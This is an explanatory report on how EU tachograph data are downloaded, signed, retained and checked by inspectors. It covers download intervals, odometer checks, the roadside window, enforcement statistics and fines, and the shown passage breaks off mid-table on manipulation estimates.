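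Remote downloading doesn't change the legal deadlines, but it makes much shorter intervals practical. With a successful download every day, the memory margin rises to about 365 for a vehicle unit and 28 for an older driver card. Even the driver with 60 deliveries a day would have weeks to spare before records were overwritten. Frequent copying also limits losses from other causes. If a fire destroys a lorry 89 days after the last download, the company loses all 89 days of the vehicle unit's records, but with nightly downloads it would lose at most a day.

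The company still has to check that the files arrive. A broken device or an expired company card could stop the transfers, and the driver might not notice. The system can read a driver card only while the card is in a connected tachograph, so if a driver takes the card home after a shift and resigns the next morning, the company may have to ask for it back to copy the last day's work.

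## How can an inspector trust a copy held by the company?

A company that has broken the rules has a reason to alter its copy of the data. Digital signatures let inspectors detect changes, because the company never has the secret key stored in the vehicle unit or driver card. But a company can still withhold a file, and a tachograph will sign false data if its sensor supplies them, so inspectors also need ways to find missing records and check the device itself.

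### Copying and signing the data

Under the European Commission's protocol, a download from the vehicle unit works like this:

1. The company inserts its company card. The card and the vehicle unit exchange certificates, and each has to prove that it holds a genuine secret key. In first-generation equipment, each signs a random number from the other. The number is new every time, so a recording of an earlier exchange is useless.
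2. The reader, which may be a laptop, requests the overview. This step is compulsory because the overview contains the certificates that an inspector will need to check the signatures.
3. The person doing the download selects the other data: activities on particular days, events and faults, detailed speed, or technical data such as calibrations.
4. The vehicle unit sends the data in pieces of up to 255 bytes. Each message includes a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, so the reader can detect a transmission error and ask for the piece again.
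5. The vehicle unit adds a signature to each part of the data, and the reader saves everything from the session in one file.

The checksum does not protect against fraud, because anyone who changes the data can calculate a new checksum. However, only the vehicle unit can make its signature.

Downloading directly from a driver card is simpler. The card and the reader don't authenticate each other, because the rules treat the reader as outside the secure part of the system. The card itself hashes and signs each file. A compromised reader could corrupt the copy, but it couldn't produce a valid signature for false data.

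### Checking a signature

An inspector checks the signature through a chain of certificates, each a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular authority or device. A European authority certifies each country's key, and each country certifies the keys of vehicle units and cards. The inspector must already have the European public key from a trusted source, but can take the other certificates from the company's file.

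If a company changes an hour of driving into rest, the vehicle unit's signature no longer matches the data. The company could sign the altered data with its own key, but it would have no national certificate for that key. If it forged one, the certificate would fail the check against the European key.

The European Commission's security rules specify different cryptography for each generation:

| | First generation | Smart tachographs |
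|---|---|---|
| Signatures | RSA with 1,024-bit keys | ECDSA, based on elliptic curves, with keys of 256 to 521 bits |
| Hashes | SHA-1 | SHA-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512 |
| Protection of data passing between cards and vehicle units | Triple DES | AES with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits |
| Key pairs in each vehicle unit | One for all purposes | Separate pairs for authentication and for signing downloads |

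A 256-bit elliptic-curve key is much harder to break than a 1,024-bit RSA key, even though it is shorter. In 2009, the European Commission wrote of the "forthcoming obsolescence" of the first generation's security. A report by its Joint Research Centre examined the ageing of SHA-1, Triple DES and the RSA key length. Older domestic vehicles still use these methods, and a newer component generally has to use them too when it exchanges data with an old one.

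The European authority must create a new root key for smart tachographs every 17 years. Before creating each key, it must assess how strong the key has to be to stay secure for the next 34 years.

The lifetimes of the signing certificates also allow for the download intervals. A smart vehicle unit's certificate lasts three months longer than the unit's normal working life of 15 years, and a driver card's lasts a month longer than the card's five years. The company can therefore still obtain a signed copy of the last records after the device expires.

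The security rules don't specify what an inspector should do if a signature fails the check. Courts have not relied much on the signatures. *Does Bob Go to Jail?*, a 2007 talk by the Cambridge computer security researcher Ross Anderson, described what happened when European criminal courts began to receive signed tachograph data in late 2006. Judges disliked the signatures, which appeared as strings of hexadecimal digits. Police instead used their standard procedure for evidence. They printed the record twice, sealed the second copy in a bag for the appeal court and filled in a log book.

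### Company locks and the download log

When several companies use the same lorry, company locks separate their data. A lock consists of a company card number, a start time and an end time. A company starts its lock by "locking in" with its card, and the lock ends when that company locks out or another locks in. Under the European Commission (2016) rules, companies can lock in or out only in real time, so nobody can backdate a lock.

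This can cause trouble when a lorry is sold. Suppose company A locks in on 1 March and sells the lorry to company B on 1 June without locking out. If B doesn't lock in until 10 June, B's first nine days of driving fall under A's lock. B must download those data but can't open them with its own card, though an inspector can open them with a control card.

The list of locks also shows inspectors which company to ask about each period. The list is part of the signed overview, so they can read it in a downloaded file as well as in the lorry.

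The overview in each file downloaded from a vehicle unit includes the unit's record of the previous download, which an inspector can use to spot a missing file. Suppose a company hands over files from 1 March and 20 August, and the August overview dates the previous download to 25 May. The inspector can then ask for the May file. But if two files in a row are missing, the overview gives the date of only the later one.

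For each inspection, the vehicle unit records the date, the control card number and the type of check. If the inspector downloaded data, it also records the oldest and newest days downloaded.

### A genuine file may not be the whole record

The vehicle unit signs each day's activities separately. A company can therefore download only the days it needs, but no signature covers the whole file. If the company removed Wednesday's records and handed over the rest of the week, every remaining signature would still be valid.

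Inspectors can look for gaps in the company's copy using the date range in the overview and the numbered daily records on a driver card. If the vehicle unit still has the data, they can also download it again and compare it with the company's copy.

One lorry's records can also lead an inspector to another lorry. When a driver inserts a card, the vehicle unit copies from it the registration number of the last vehicle the driver used and the time the driver withdrew the card from that vehicle. If a company claims to have four lorries but their records keep showing the registration number of a fifth, the inspector can ask for the fifth lorry's records.

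### The odometer check

The odometer is often the most useful check for gaps. The vehicle unit stores the odometer reading whenever someone inserts or withdraws a driver card, and at midnight. If nobody has moved the lorry between two card sessions, the first reading of the new session should match the last reading of the old one.

Suppose a company provides these records for one week:

| Day | Card inserted | Card withdrawn | Distance in the session |
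|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 412,000 km | 412,460 km | 460 km |
| Tuesday | 412,460 km | 412,900 km | 440 km |
| Thursday | 413,380 km | 413,790 km | 410 km |

The records for Monday and Tuesday are consistent, but between Tuesday evening and Thursday morning the lorry travelled 413,380 − 412,900 = 480 km. At an average of 80 km/h, that is six hours of driving for which the company has provided no records.

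The inspector would then ask for Wednesday's file. It may contain an ordinary card session that the company wanted to hide. If it contains no session, someone probably drove without a card, which the vehicle unit should also have recorded. The inspector also has to rule out innocent explanations for a gap in the odometer readings. A mechanic may have moved the lorry a kilometre or two around the yard, or a workshop may have changed the odometer value during calibration, in which case the calibration record would show the old and new values.

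The odometer uses the same motion sensor as the driving records, so this check fails if the sensor doesn't report the journey. The lorry could then travel 480 km on Wednesday without changing the odometer reading, and the records for Tuesday and Thursday would still match.

An inspector can check odometer readings against satellite positions. If a lorry ends one working day in Lyon and starts the next in Hamburg with the same odometer reading, it has moved more than 900 km without recording any distance. Unless it was carried by train, something is wrong with the record.

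Inspectors can also use evidence from outside the tachograph, such as fuel receipts, delivery notes and ferry tickets. *Monitoring and Metering*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook on security engineering (2020), describes how British authorities compare a sample of recorded journeys with number-plate camera data. If the records disagree, the authorities look more closely at the company.

A signature also shows only whose card was in the slot, not who was driving. Anderson reports that some drivers borrow a card from a friend or obtain a second one in another country. Since 2018, EU countries have had to share data through the Tachonet system, which can help them catch people applying for more than one card. Anderson wrote that the system didn't seem to work very well, partly because a driver may give a slightly different name in each country.

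### Can the inspector trust the tachograph itself?

Before a manufacturer can sell a new model of tachograph, a member state must certify that it meets the legal requirements, a process called type approval. The European Commission also requires the vehicle unit, the cards, the motion sensor and any separate satellite receiver to have security certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing products against written security requirements. The company's reader and archive do not need this security certification.

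Certification applies to a tachograph model, but someone could still tamper with the unit in a particular lorry. Approved workshops therefore seal the equipment and store the type and number of each seal in the vehicle unit's calibration record. If the number on a seal doesn't match the record, an officer can suspect that someone broke and replaced the original. The officer can also compare the serial number of the connected motion sensor with the one the workshop recorded.

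EU law requires a workshop to inspect each tachograph at least every two years to check that it works properly, that its settings match the vehicle and that nobody has attached a manipulation device. If someone attached such a device the day after an inspection, the company could download false but correctly signed data eight times, once every 90 days, before the next inspection.

Smart tachographs check for such problems between inspections. They compare the motion sensor's signal with movement calculated from satellite positions and record a "vehicle motion conflict" if the two do not match. This comparison needs satellite reception, and the tachograph suspends it while a lorry is on a ferry or train.

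The system also depends on honest workshops, which can change a tachograph's settings and may rely on business from the companies whose lorries they inspect. Commercial Motor's *Beating the fraudsters* reports that a 2011 proposal included regular and unannounced audits of workshops and measures against conflicts of interest. James Firth of the Freight Transport Association, which represents British transport companies, worried that companies with their own workshops might no longer be allowed to recalibrate their tachographs. The 2014 regulation included both the audits and the conflict-of-interest measures.

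Workshop cards need particular protection because, as Anderson notes, misuse of one can make days of records unreadable. In Britain, mechanics must pass a criminal-record check to get a card. Anderson considers this a limited safeguard because the owners of a dishonest workshop can set up another company after a conviction.

### Ross Anderson's warnings in 1998

Anderson studied the plans for digital tachographs long before they became compulsory, in research funded by the British transport department. His 1998 paper, *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, warned that the devices could lead to "a large-scale breakdown in control".

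Anderson's most serious objection was that the prototype cards seemed to share secret keys. Their specifications mentioned digital signatures, but the layout of the cards had no room for signature keys. He concluded that the "signatures" were really codes made with a common secret. He estimated that the laboratory equipment needed to extract a secret from a card would cost about 150,000 ecus, the unit that preceded the euro. If the cards shared a secret, criminals who extracted it once could forge any card and any record.

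The final design largely solved this problem by giving every vehicle unit and card its own key pair. A criminal who extracts the key from one driver card can forge that card's records but nobody else's. The security rules for both generations still rely on some shared secrets, including a master key used to pair motion sensors with vehicle units. The rules split this key between vehicle units and workshop cards so that neither contains the whole key. For smart tachographs, the European authority also replaces the master key whenever it creates a new root key.

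Anderson also objected to the loss of detail. Under a microscope, the speed trace on a paper disc was accurate to about a second, and an inspector could compare it with the journey the driver claimed to have made. The digital prototypes kept detailed speed for only 24 hours and recorded the start and end of a journey only by region. Anderson argued that an experienced inspector might notice something odd about a manipulated paper disc, whereas a digital record would either show a violation or not.

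Later designs fixed only part of this. Smart tachographs record positions, which makes it much easier to check a claimed journey. But they still don't have to keep detailed speed data for longer than earlier devices did, and in 2020 Anderson still considered the loss of detail a problem for enforcement.

The table compares some of his other warnings with what happened later.

| Warning in 1998 | Later change | Solved? |
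|---|---|---|
| Each country could decide whether companies had to download data | EU law made downloads compulsory and, in 2010, set maximum intervals | Yes |
| Drivers could hide hours by working partly with a paper tachograph and partly with a digital one | Vehicles in international transport had to replace paper tachographs by the end of 2024 | Partly; domestic vehicles can keep them |
| Companies could blame a disk crash for missing records | Inspectors can download the vehicle unit again | Partly; only while it still has the data |
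| Each manufacturer could decide how to protect the sensor's signal | Encryption became compulsory, and newer tachographs check the signal against another source of movement data | Partly; the sensor itself remains open to attack |
| Drivers could destroy a card to remove a record, then legally drive for 15 days without one | The vehicle unit has its own record, but the 15-day allowance remains | Partly |

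The 2006 regulation requires companies in every EU member state to download their data. Anderson's claim in a 2020 chapter that countries can still choose whether to require downloads is therefore wrong for the EU.

Anderson also called the planned launch in 2000 unrealistic, and digital tachographs did not become compulsory until 2006. His prediction of widespread card forgery has proved less accurate. The frauds in his 2020 chapter mostly involve genuine cards used by the wrong people, misuse of workshop cards and false movement signals, none of which requires a forged signature. He nevertheless concluded that switching to digital tachographs had brought no overall improvement, although nobody had collected statistics comparing fraud on the two kinds of device.

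## How far back can inspectors look?

Inspectors who visit a company's premises can ask for the past 12 months of data. If they stop one of its vehicles on the road, the driver must be able to show records for the current day and the previous 56 days.

### Twelve months at the premises

Article 10(5)(a)(ii) of the European Parliament and Council's 2006 regulation on driving and rest times requires a company to keep all the data it downloads for at least 12 months after recording. The company must also make the data accessible from its premises if an inspector asks. The files can be on a server elsewhere, as long as someone at the premises can open them. The same requirements apply to vans that came under the tachograph rules in July 2026. A leaflet for van drivers from the European Labour Authority (2026), an EU agency that deals with cross-border work, lists the 12-month rule among the employer's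 main duties.

The 12 months start when the tachograph records the data, not when the company downloads them. Suppose a company downloads a vehicle unit on 30 May and the file covers 1 March to 29 May. The company may delete the records for 1 March on 1 March the following year, but must keep those for 29 May until 29 May that year. Since they are all in one file, the easiest solution is to keep the whole file until its newest records are a year old.

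The 2014 tachograph regulation also requires companies to give drivers the data from their own cards on request, along with a printed version. A driver who asks regularly will have a record that the company can't delete, which could help in a dispute about working hours.

Companies must keep several other kinds of record, and the periods differ. The European Commission's *Driving & rest times*, a set of questions and answers on the 2020 reforms, gives the main ones:

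| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Tachograph records | 1 year |
| Duty rosters | 1 year after the period they cover |
| Working-time records | 2 years |

The two-year rule comes from Directive 2002/15/EC, which limits a driver's total working time, including loading and other jobs. In 2020, the EU extended checks at the roadside and at company premises to cover these rules. An inspector checking work done 18 months ago may therefore find the company's list of hours but no tachograph data to compare it with. A company that uses its tachograph files as its working-time records must keep them for the full two years.

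National rules may also require a longer period. In early advice, the Joint Research Centre told companies to keep card and vehicle unit data for at least a year and to ask their national authority for the exact period, since it could vary by country.

### The lorry as a second copy

The vehicle unit must be able to hold a year of average activity, and the company must keep its copies for about as long. An inspector can therefore compare the company's archive with the data on the vehicle unit for most of the retention period. The 2014 regulation encourages this by directing inspectors who visit a company to check tachographs and driver cards on site where appropriate, and by requiring member states to give them control cards and the tools to download and analyse the data.

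The table shows where an inspector should find a record. It assumes average activity every day, minimum memory sizes and a company that downloads as late as the rules allow.

| Age of the record | In the vehicle unit? | On the driver card? | In the company's archive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 28 days | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not yet |
| 29 to 56 days | Yes | Only on version 2 cards | Card data yes, vehicle unit data perhaps not yet |
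| 57 to 90 days | Yes | No | Card data yes, vehicle unit data perhaps not yet |
| 91 days to 12 months | Yes | No | Yes |
| More than 12 months | Only if the vehicle is less busy than average | No | Not required |

The lorry may hold the only copy of its data for up to three months. After that, the company has a copy too. A company that wants to hide a week's records can delete its own file, but the vehicle unit has no function that lets the company or the driver erase a chosen week. An inspector who finds the lorry in the yard can download that week again.

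The comparison is useful against missing or altered files. It doesn't help against a manipulated motion sensor, which makes both copies false.

There are also several situations in which the second copy is missing:

- **The vehicle is busy.** With twice the average activity, a vehicle unit with the minimum memory goes back only six months. For the other six, the inspector depends on the company.
- **The vehicle has gone.** If the company has sold or scrapped the lorry, or if it is on a long trip abroad, the inspector has to find it first.
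- **A workshop has replaced the vehicle unit.** According to the Joint Research Centre, the workshop has to download the data from the old unit and give them to the company. The company then has both copies. It still can't alter the signed data, but it could claim never to have received the file.
- **The driver entered the activity by hand.** The vehicle unit doesn't store such entries, so once the driver card has overwritten them, the company's download may be the only copy.

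Legislators foresaw the second of these problems. The 1985 regulation, as amended, required member states to ensure that data stayed available for 365 days even if the equipment was sold or decommissioned. The 2014 regulation that replaced it does not include this duty. The main protection now is the company's obligation to download all its data before it loses access to the vehicle.

### From one week to eight at the roadside

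A roadside officer usually can't see the company's archive and has to rely on what the driver and the lorry carry. The roadside window is the number of past days for which the driver must be able to show records. It has grown in stages:

| Start | Records the driver must be able to show |
|---|---|
| Paper era | The current week and the last day of driving in the week before |
| May 2006 | The current week and the previous 15 days |
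| January 2008 | The current day and the previous 28 days |
| 31 December 2024 | The current day and the previous 56 days |

When digital tachographs were introduced, the Joint Research Centre explained that driver cards could hold 28 days of records and vehicle units 365, but that roadside checks would continue to cover 7 days.

The 2006 regulation made use of the extra memory. The European Parliament and Council noted that an earlier directive had confined roadside checks to daily driving, daily rest and breaks. They expected electronic records to eventually let officers also check weekly rest and whether drivers had made up for shortened rests. They chose a window of the preceding 28 days, the same number as on the card, plus the day of the check, which made it one day longer than an average card had to hold. This rarely mattered, because drivers have to take weekly rests and a rest day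 needs very little memory.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2020/1054* (2020) extended the period to 56 days. Its preamble justifies this in almost the same words that the 2006 regulation used for 28 days. It says that officers must be able to check that drivers followed the rules throughout the period, to guarantee effective enforcement. It gives no reason for choosing eight weeks over, say, six.

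One likely reason is that the same regulation changed the weekly rest rules. Drivers who carry goods internationally may now take two shortened weekly rests in a row while outside the country where their company is established, provided that any four consecutive weeks include at least four weekly rests, two of them full. The law counts weeks from Monday to Sunday, so a 29-day window includes four complete weeks only if the check is on a Monday or at the very end of a Sunday. On any other day, it includes three complete weeks and parts of two others. A 57-day window always includes at least seven complete weeks, enough to check four overlapping four-week periods.

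The longer window also gives officers more time to catch a driver who never makes up for a shortened rest. Suppose a driver takes only 24 hours of rest from Saturday evening in week 1. The driver has until the end of week 4, day 28, to take the other 21 hours, so an officer can't establish a breach before day 29. The shortened rest began on day 6, so an officer could see it until day 34 with the old window and can see it until day 62 with the new one. The period in which a check can prove the offence has therefore grown from six days to 34.

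The Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *New requirements applying to tachographs* confirms that in Norway, which applies the EU tachograph rules, the 56-day window covers both domestic and international transport. So a driver must show 56 days of records even if the lorry never leaves the country and still has an old tachograph.

The window is the minimum the driver must produce, and an officer with a control card can also read older data in the vehicle unit. But if the driver was in another lorry ten weeks ago, the officer would need that lorry or the company's archive for those records.

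Officers can't check past compliance with some rules. For example, drivers must not take their full weekly rest in the cab, but tachographs don't record where a driver sleeps. According to the European Commission, officers can't demand proof of where a driver spent earlier weekly rests, and can fine a driver only if they find them taking a full weekly rest in the vehicle during the check.

Other rules are easier to check at the company's premises. For example, a company must organise work so that its drivers can return home every three or four weeks. In its answers, the European Commission suggests tachograph records, duty rosters or travel tickets as evidence. The company keeps these at its premises, and the driver doesn't have to carry them. An officer who has doubts after a roadside check can ask the authorities in the company's home country for more information.

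### When the driver card is too small

When the new window took effect at the end of 2024, many drivers still had valid cards that might not cover it. Older driver cards need to hold only 28 days of average activity, and a card can be valid for up to five years. The European Commission's *Tachograph* page describes the driver card as storing at least 56 days, but the technical rules guarantee this only for version 2 cards.

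The 2014 regulation itself is vague on this point. A driver in a vehicle with a digital tachograph must be able to produce:

- the driver card
- any manual records and printouts from the current day and the previous 56 days
- paper record sheets from the same period, if the driver has also used a vehicle with a paper tachograph

The 56 days apply to the second and third items. The article doesn't specify how many days of data the card itself must contain. A driver who hands over an older card that has overwritten the first four weeks could argue that nothing on the list is missing, even though the officer can't check all 56 days.

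At first, the industry prepared for strict enforcement. RHA's *New 56 day tacho rules*, advice from an association of British road hauliers, said there was no sign of a grace period and that the association expected officers to enforce the rules rigidly. It said version 2 cards would have enough capacity, but cards for version 1 smart tachographs might not.

The European Commission acknowledged in a 2026 set of questions and answers that some older cards may not be able to store the whole period, according to trans.info's *EU clarifies tachograph checks*. The Commission said the company can send the downloaded data to the driver electronically, or the driver can carry printouts. Trans.info's *EU clarifies border-crossing records* adds that gaps caused by an older card's technical limits are not automatically an infringement if the driver can document the activities in another way.

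These answers leave officers some discretion and do not bind the courts. The European Commission noted in its earlier set of answers that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of EU law.

The company should normally be able to supply the missing records from its archive. Suppose a driver's older card holds exactly 28 days of records, with something recorded every day, even if only rest. The company downloads the card on days 28 and 56, and an officer stops the driver on day 83. The officer can check records back to day 27, but the card goes back only to day 56, so the company's two downloads should cover the earlier days.

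| Days | Where the records are |
|---|---|
| 27 and 28 | The company's download from day 28 |
| 29 to 55 | The company's download from day 56 |
| 56 to 83 | The driver card |

No data are missing, but the company has to send the driver two files. This explains how the window could double while, according to RHA, the download intervals stayed the same. But if the company missed the download on day 56, the records from day 29 onwards would start to disappear from the card, and neither the driver nor the company could produce them.

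An officer with suitable equipment can check the digital signature on a downloaded file. A printout is easier to read at the roadside, but an officer who doubts it needs another record to compare it with.

The vehicle unit can sometimes provide that record. If a driver has used the same lorry for the past eight weeks, its vehicle unit should still hold all the driving times, and an officer can read them on the spot. A small card therefore causes the most trouble for drivers who often change vehicles. Older cards also have no space for automatically recorded border crossings. According to trans.info, the European Commission's solution is for officers to read the crossings directly from a version 2 vehicle unit, but that unit won't hold crossings the driver made in a different lorry.

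Since the 2020 amendment, the authority that issued a driver card may also, but doesn't have to, require the driver to replace it if this is necessary to comply with the technical specifications. A new card doesn't solve the problem immediately, because it starts empty. For the first eight weeks, the driver still needs the old card, printouts or files from the company to show the earlier days.

The problem will fade as older cards expire. According to trans.info, different generations of cards will coexist until August 2028, five years after version 2 tachographs became compulsory in new vehicles.

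Drivers with cards from outside the EU may wait longer for a card with the newer functions. Many work for EU companies but hold cards issued under the AETR, an agreement that applies similar rules in other European countries and parts of Asia. When such a card expires, the European Commission advises the driver and the company to reconsider where the driver normally lives and, if appropriate, to apply for a card from an EU country. Until then, drivers whose cards lack the newer functions must still show the required records in some other way.

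### Signals from a passing lorry

Remote early detection, the use of a smart tachograph's radio to choose which lorries to stop, gives officers very little history. The tachograph sends data only when an officer's equipment requests them, and the two devices have to authenticate each other. The European Parliament and Council limited the message to these items:

- signs of possible tampering: the latest attempted security breach, the longest power interruption, sensor faults, motion data errors and conflicts between the motion sensor and other evidence of movement
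- misuse of cards: driving without a valid card and inserting a card while driving
- settings: clock adjustments and calibration data, including the dates of the two latest calibrations
- the vehicle's registration number and the speed recorded by the tachograph
- whether the driver has exceeded the maximum driving time, which the 2020 amendment added

The list does not include the driver's name or the record of daily activities, so an officer can't use the radio to add up a fortnight's driving or check a weekly rest. The item on driving time may show that something is wrong, but the officer has to stop the lorry to find out what happened.

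If a lorry passes at 80 km/h while its tachograph shows it standing still, the motion signal is probably false. An officer can discover this from the recorded speed without looking at any past data.

The law also prevents authorities from using these messages to build up a history. They may store the data only for the duration of a roadside check and must delete them within three hours, unless the data indicate possible manipulation or misuse. If an officer then stops the lorry and doesn't confirm the suspicion, the authority must delete those data too. This protects drivers from routine tracking but makes patterns over time harder to see. A small clock adjustment may look harmless to each officer who reads it, and without stored messages officers can't tell that it happens every week.

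Officers can still stop a vehicle that sends a clean message, either at random or because the company has a poor record. They also can't check every lorry by radio, because tachographs from before the smart generation don't have one. Member states had until 2024 to buy the equipment, and the law requires them to do so only "to an appropriate extent", according to their own needs and strategies.

### Limits on using and keeping the data

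Tachograph records show where drivers were, when they worked and when they slept, so data protection law limits how others may use the records. Article 7 of the 2014 regulation requires member states to ensure that anyone who processes personal data under the regulation does so only to check compliance with a specific list of transport and working-time laws. It names satellite positions, remote detection, electronic exchanges about driver cards and the records kept by companies as needing particular protection.

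The device's design provides some of the protection. A smart tachograph needs to track the lorry's position to check the motion sensor, but it may permanently store only the positions that the law lists, such as those at the start and end of the working day and at border crossings. It must automatically delete the rest when they are no longer needed, and no user may access them before then. An inspector can therefore see that a lorry crossed from France into Spain on a certain day, but can't reconstruct its whole route.

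External devices, such as those used for fleet management, can also receive live data from the tachograph through a standard interface. They may access personal data, including positions, only with the driver's verifiable consent. Companies must tell their drivers that officers can read the tachograph remotely.

The tachograph regulations set a minimum retention period for a company's files but no maximum. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need them. It sets no fixed period, so a company with old files must be able to justify keeping them.

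In Germany, section 4(3) of the Fahrpersonalgesetz, the act on driving personnel, requires a company to delete the copied data by 31 March of the calendar year after the retention period ends, unless it needs them for other legal duties, such as keeping working-time records. The vehicle unit has no such deadline, so a lorry with a single driver may still hold driving times that the company has already had to delete.

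## Do companies comply, and what do checks find?

In 2021 and 2022, inspectors in the EU found about 3 million offences, or 2.7 for every 100 working days they checked. More than a third concerned missing records. But the official statistics don't show how often companies download data late or let a tachograph overwrite it, so the effect of the download rule is unknown.

### How much must states check?

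*Directive 2006/22/EC* (2006, since amended) requires each EU member state to check at least 3% of the days that drivers work under the tachograph rules. Roadside checks must account for at least 30% of the days checked, and checks at company premises for at least 50%.

The quota is measured in days of work, not vehicles, so an officer who stops one lorry and reads 20 days of work from the driver's card has checked 20 days. The longer roadside window makes the quota easier to meet because a single stop can now cover about twice as many days as before.

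The latest EU-wide figures cover 2021 and 2022. They come from a Commission report, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024), and from a statistical supplement, the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024). The days per driver in this table are calculated from the other figures.

| | Roadside | Company premises |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers checked | 3.75 million | 582,000 |
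| Working days checked | 72.4 million | 39.3 million |
| Days checked per driver | 19 | 68 |
| Offences found | 1.53 million | 1.50 million |
| Offences per 100 working days | 2.11 | 3.81 |

On average, states checked 4.7% of working days. Romania checked 21.3%, but Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia missed the 3% minimum. Only eight states met the targets for both roadside and premises checks.

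The Commission puts the overall split at 53% roadside and 47% premises. This appears to be an average of the national percentages, which gives Malta as much weight as Germany. When the national figures are added together, premises checks account for only 35% of the days, much further from the 50% target.

The Commission concludes from the higher offence rate that checks at premises are more efficient. But the directive requires states to check a company's premises after finding serious offences at the roadside, so inspectors visit many companies already under suspicion. Inspectors at premises also see more of each driver's work than they would at the roadside, which makes it easier to find breaches of rules that cover several weeks.

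### Late and incomplete reports

All 27 states sent figures on driving and rest times, but many missed the deadline of 30 September 2023. The last report arrived on 30 May 2024, eight months late. The Commission doesn't name the late states, but it does identify some that left out data:

- Latvia did not report the offences it found at company premises.
- Lithuania could not separate its checks by type of tachograph because of a technical error.
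- Cyprus, Finland and Greece gave no information on joint checks with other countries.

Only 21 states reported on the separate working-time rules. The Commission does not appear to have published the next report, for 2023 and 2024, yet, although states had to submit their figures by 30 September 2025.

Missing data can distort the results. Latvia has the lowest offence rate in the EU, 0.08 per 100 working days, but its roadside rate is 0.27. The 0.08 figure seems to include the days Latvia checked at premises but none of the offences it found there.

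Some changes are also too large to plausibly reflect changes in drivers' behaviour. Slovenia's roadside rate rose from 2.69 to 44.67 in two years, more likely because Slovenia changed how it selected vehicles or counted offences than because offending increased sixteenfold.

### How many offences concern records?

The European Commission divides the offences into six groups.

| Type of offence | Roadside | Premises | Total |
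|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks | 15% | 20% | 18% |
| Rest periods | 24% | 15% | 19% |
| Driving time | 19% | 9% | 14% |
| Missing driving time records | 19% | 35% | 27% |
| Missing records of other work | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| Recording equipment | 11% | 13% | 12% |

Missing driving time records are the largest group of offences. Inspectors found about 525,000 of them at companies' premises, or 1.3 per 100 working days, compared with 0.4 at the roadside. They made up 74% of premises offences in Poland, 69% in Hungary and 55% in Italy.

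The Commission takes the high share at premises as a sign that companies have difficulty storing their data properly. That is one possible explanation, but a record could also be missing because:

- the driver never made it, for example by driving without a card
- the company missed a download and the tachograph overwrote the data
- the company downloaded the data but deleted or hid the file

These cases need different remedies. Remote downloading might prevent the overwriting, but it wouldn't stop a company from hiding files. The statistics combine all these cases, with no separate figures for late downloads, lost files or overwritten data.

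The limited evidence on how companies handle downloads consists of general remarks. Italian authorities said some companies had adopted better programs for downloading, storing and checking tachograph data, according to the report that EU Monitor reproduces. IRU (2010), which represents road transport companies, complained in its reply to a Commission consultation that download tools and software varied greatly in quality. It wanted official approval to become compulsory for new products.

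The figures from before 2010 are too poor to show whether companies lost more records in countries with longer download intervals. Countries chose their own intervals then, so a comparison could have suggested whether the interval mattered. In *Measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph system* (2011), a review of problems with tachographs and possible reforms, the European Commission wrote that it had no historical figures on fraud. It had introduced a sufficiently precise reporting format only in 2008.

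### How serious is a missing record?

The European Parliament and Council's directive lists offences in four classes: minor, serious, very serious and most serious. States use these classes to calculate each company's risk rating and must check companies with a high rating more often.

| Offence | Class |
|---|---|
| Falsifying, concealing, suppressing or destroying tachograph data | Most serious |
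| Having a device in the vehicle that can change the records | Most serious |
| Company fails to keep downloaded data, record sheets or printouts | Very serious |
| Data not available for at least a year | Very serious |
| Using a record sheet or driver card for longer than intended, so that data are lost | Very serious |
| Driver can't produce manual records and printouts for the roadside window | Very serious |
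| Driver can't produce a driver card | Very serious |
| Refusing a check | Very serious |

The list has no entry for a late download, so nothing in it clearly fits a company that recovers all the data on day 100 instead of day 90. A state can still fine the company under its own law. If the delay causes a gap in the records, the failure to keep them for a year can count as a very serious infringement. The entry on using a driver card for too long might also fit an overwritten card, but it doesn't mention the vehicle unit.

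Fines differ widely between countries. The European Commission gives these examples:

| Country | Fines |
|---|---|
| Denmark | 500 to 6,000 kroner for drivers and 1,000 to 12,000 kroner for companies, depending on the class of offence |
| Estonia | Up to €400 for damaging a tachograph or not using the required one |
| Netherlands | €100 to €10,375, depending on the class of offence |

Lithuania raised its fines two- to fivefold in 2022 and now treats using another driver's card as seriously as manipulation. In its 2011 review, the European Commission reported that fines for the most serious offences ranged from €58 in Malta to €5,000 or more in Austria, Cyprus, Germany and Ireland. Seven states could also imprison offenders.

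Until recently, a company could also avoid a fine because of where the offence took place. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a state could not penalise a tachograph offence committed in another member state, even if its own officers discovered it. The EU changed the law in 2024 to allow such penalties.

### Can it pay to lose a record?

For a single offence, losing the record usually leaves the company facing a more serious infringement than the offence itself. A driver who drives 96 hours in two weeks, six more than the law allows, commits a minor infringement. The offence becomes serious at 100 hours, very serious at 105 and most serious at 112.5. Failing to produce the records is a very serious infringement, so losing them would lower the class only if the driver had driven at least 112.5 hours.

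Deliberately destroying the data is classed as a "most serious infringement", but an inspector has to establish that someone destroyed them. A company that blames a broken disk may be charged only with failing to keep its records, which is one class lower.

A company may have an incentive to lose a file that shows many offences. In Denmark, fines for companies range from 1,000 to 12,000 kroner. If a file showed 13 minor offences and the authorities fined the company the minimum for each, the total would be 13,000 kroner. If they treated the missing file as a single offence, the fine would be at most 12,000 kroner.

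In 2021, the Court of Justice accepted a similar result for drivers, ruling that a driver who fails to produce record sheets for several days of the period covered by a roadside check commits one infringement and must receive only one penalty. A driver who has lost one day's record sheet therefore faces no extra penalty for losing nine more. The case concerned paper record sheets carried by drivers, so it doesn't settle how states should treat gaps in a company's archive.

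If a company loses files, the vehicle unit may still contain the data, and an inspector who recovers them can penalise the original offences as well as the loss. A very serious infringement raises the company's risk rating, and after grave or repeated offences the company can lose the "good repute" it needs to stay in the business. These consequences may matter more than the fine to a company with a valuable licence.

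### How common is manipulation?

The estimates in the European Commission's 2011 review are rough, and some came from informal conversations:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Commission calculation from 2009 inspection data | About 9% of the vehicles checked broke the rules on driving, rest or tachographs; roughly a quarter of these broke the tachograph rules |
| Member states' reports for 2007–2008 | About 300,000 recording equipment offences in 9 million roadside checks, or 3% |
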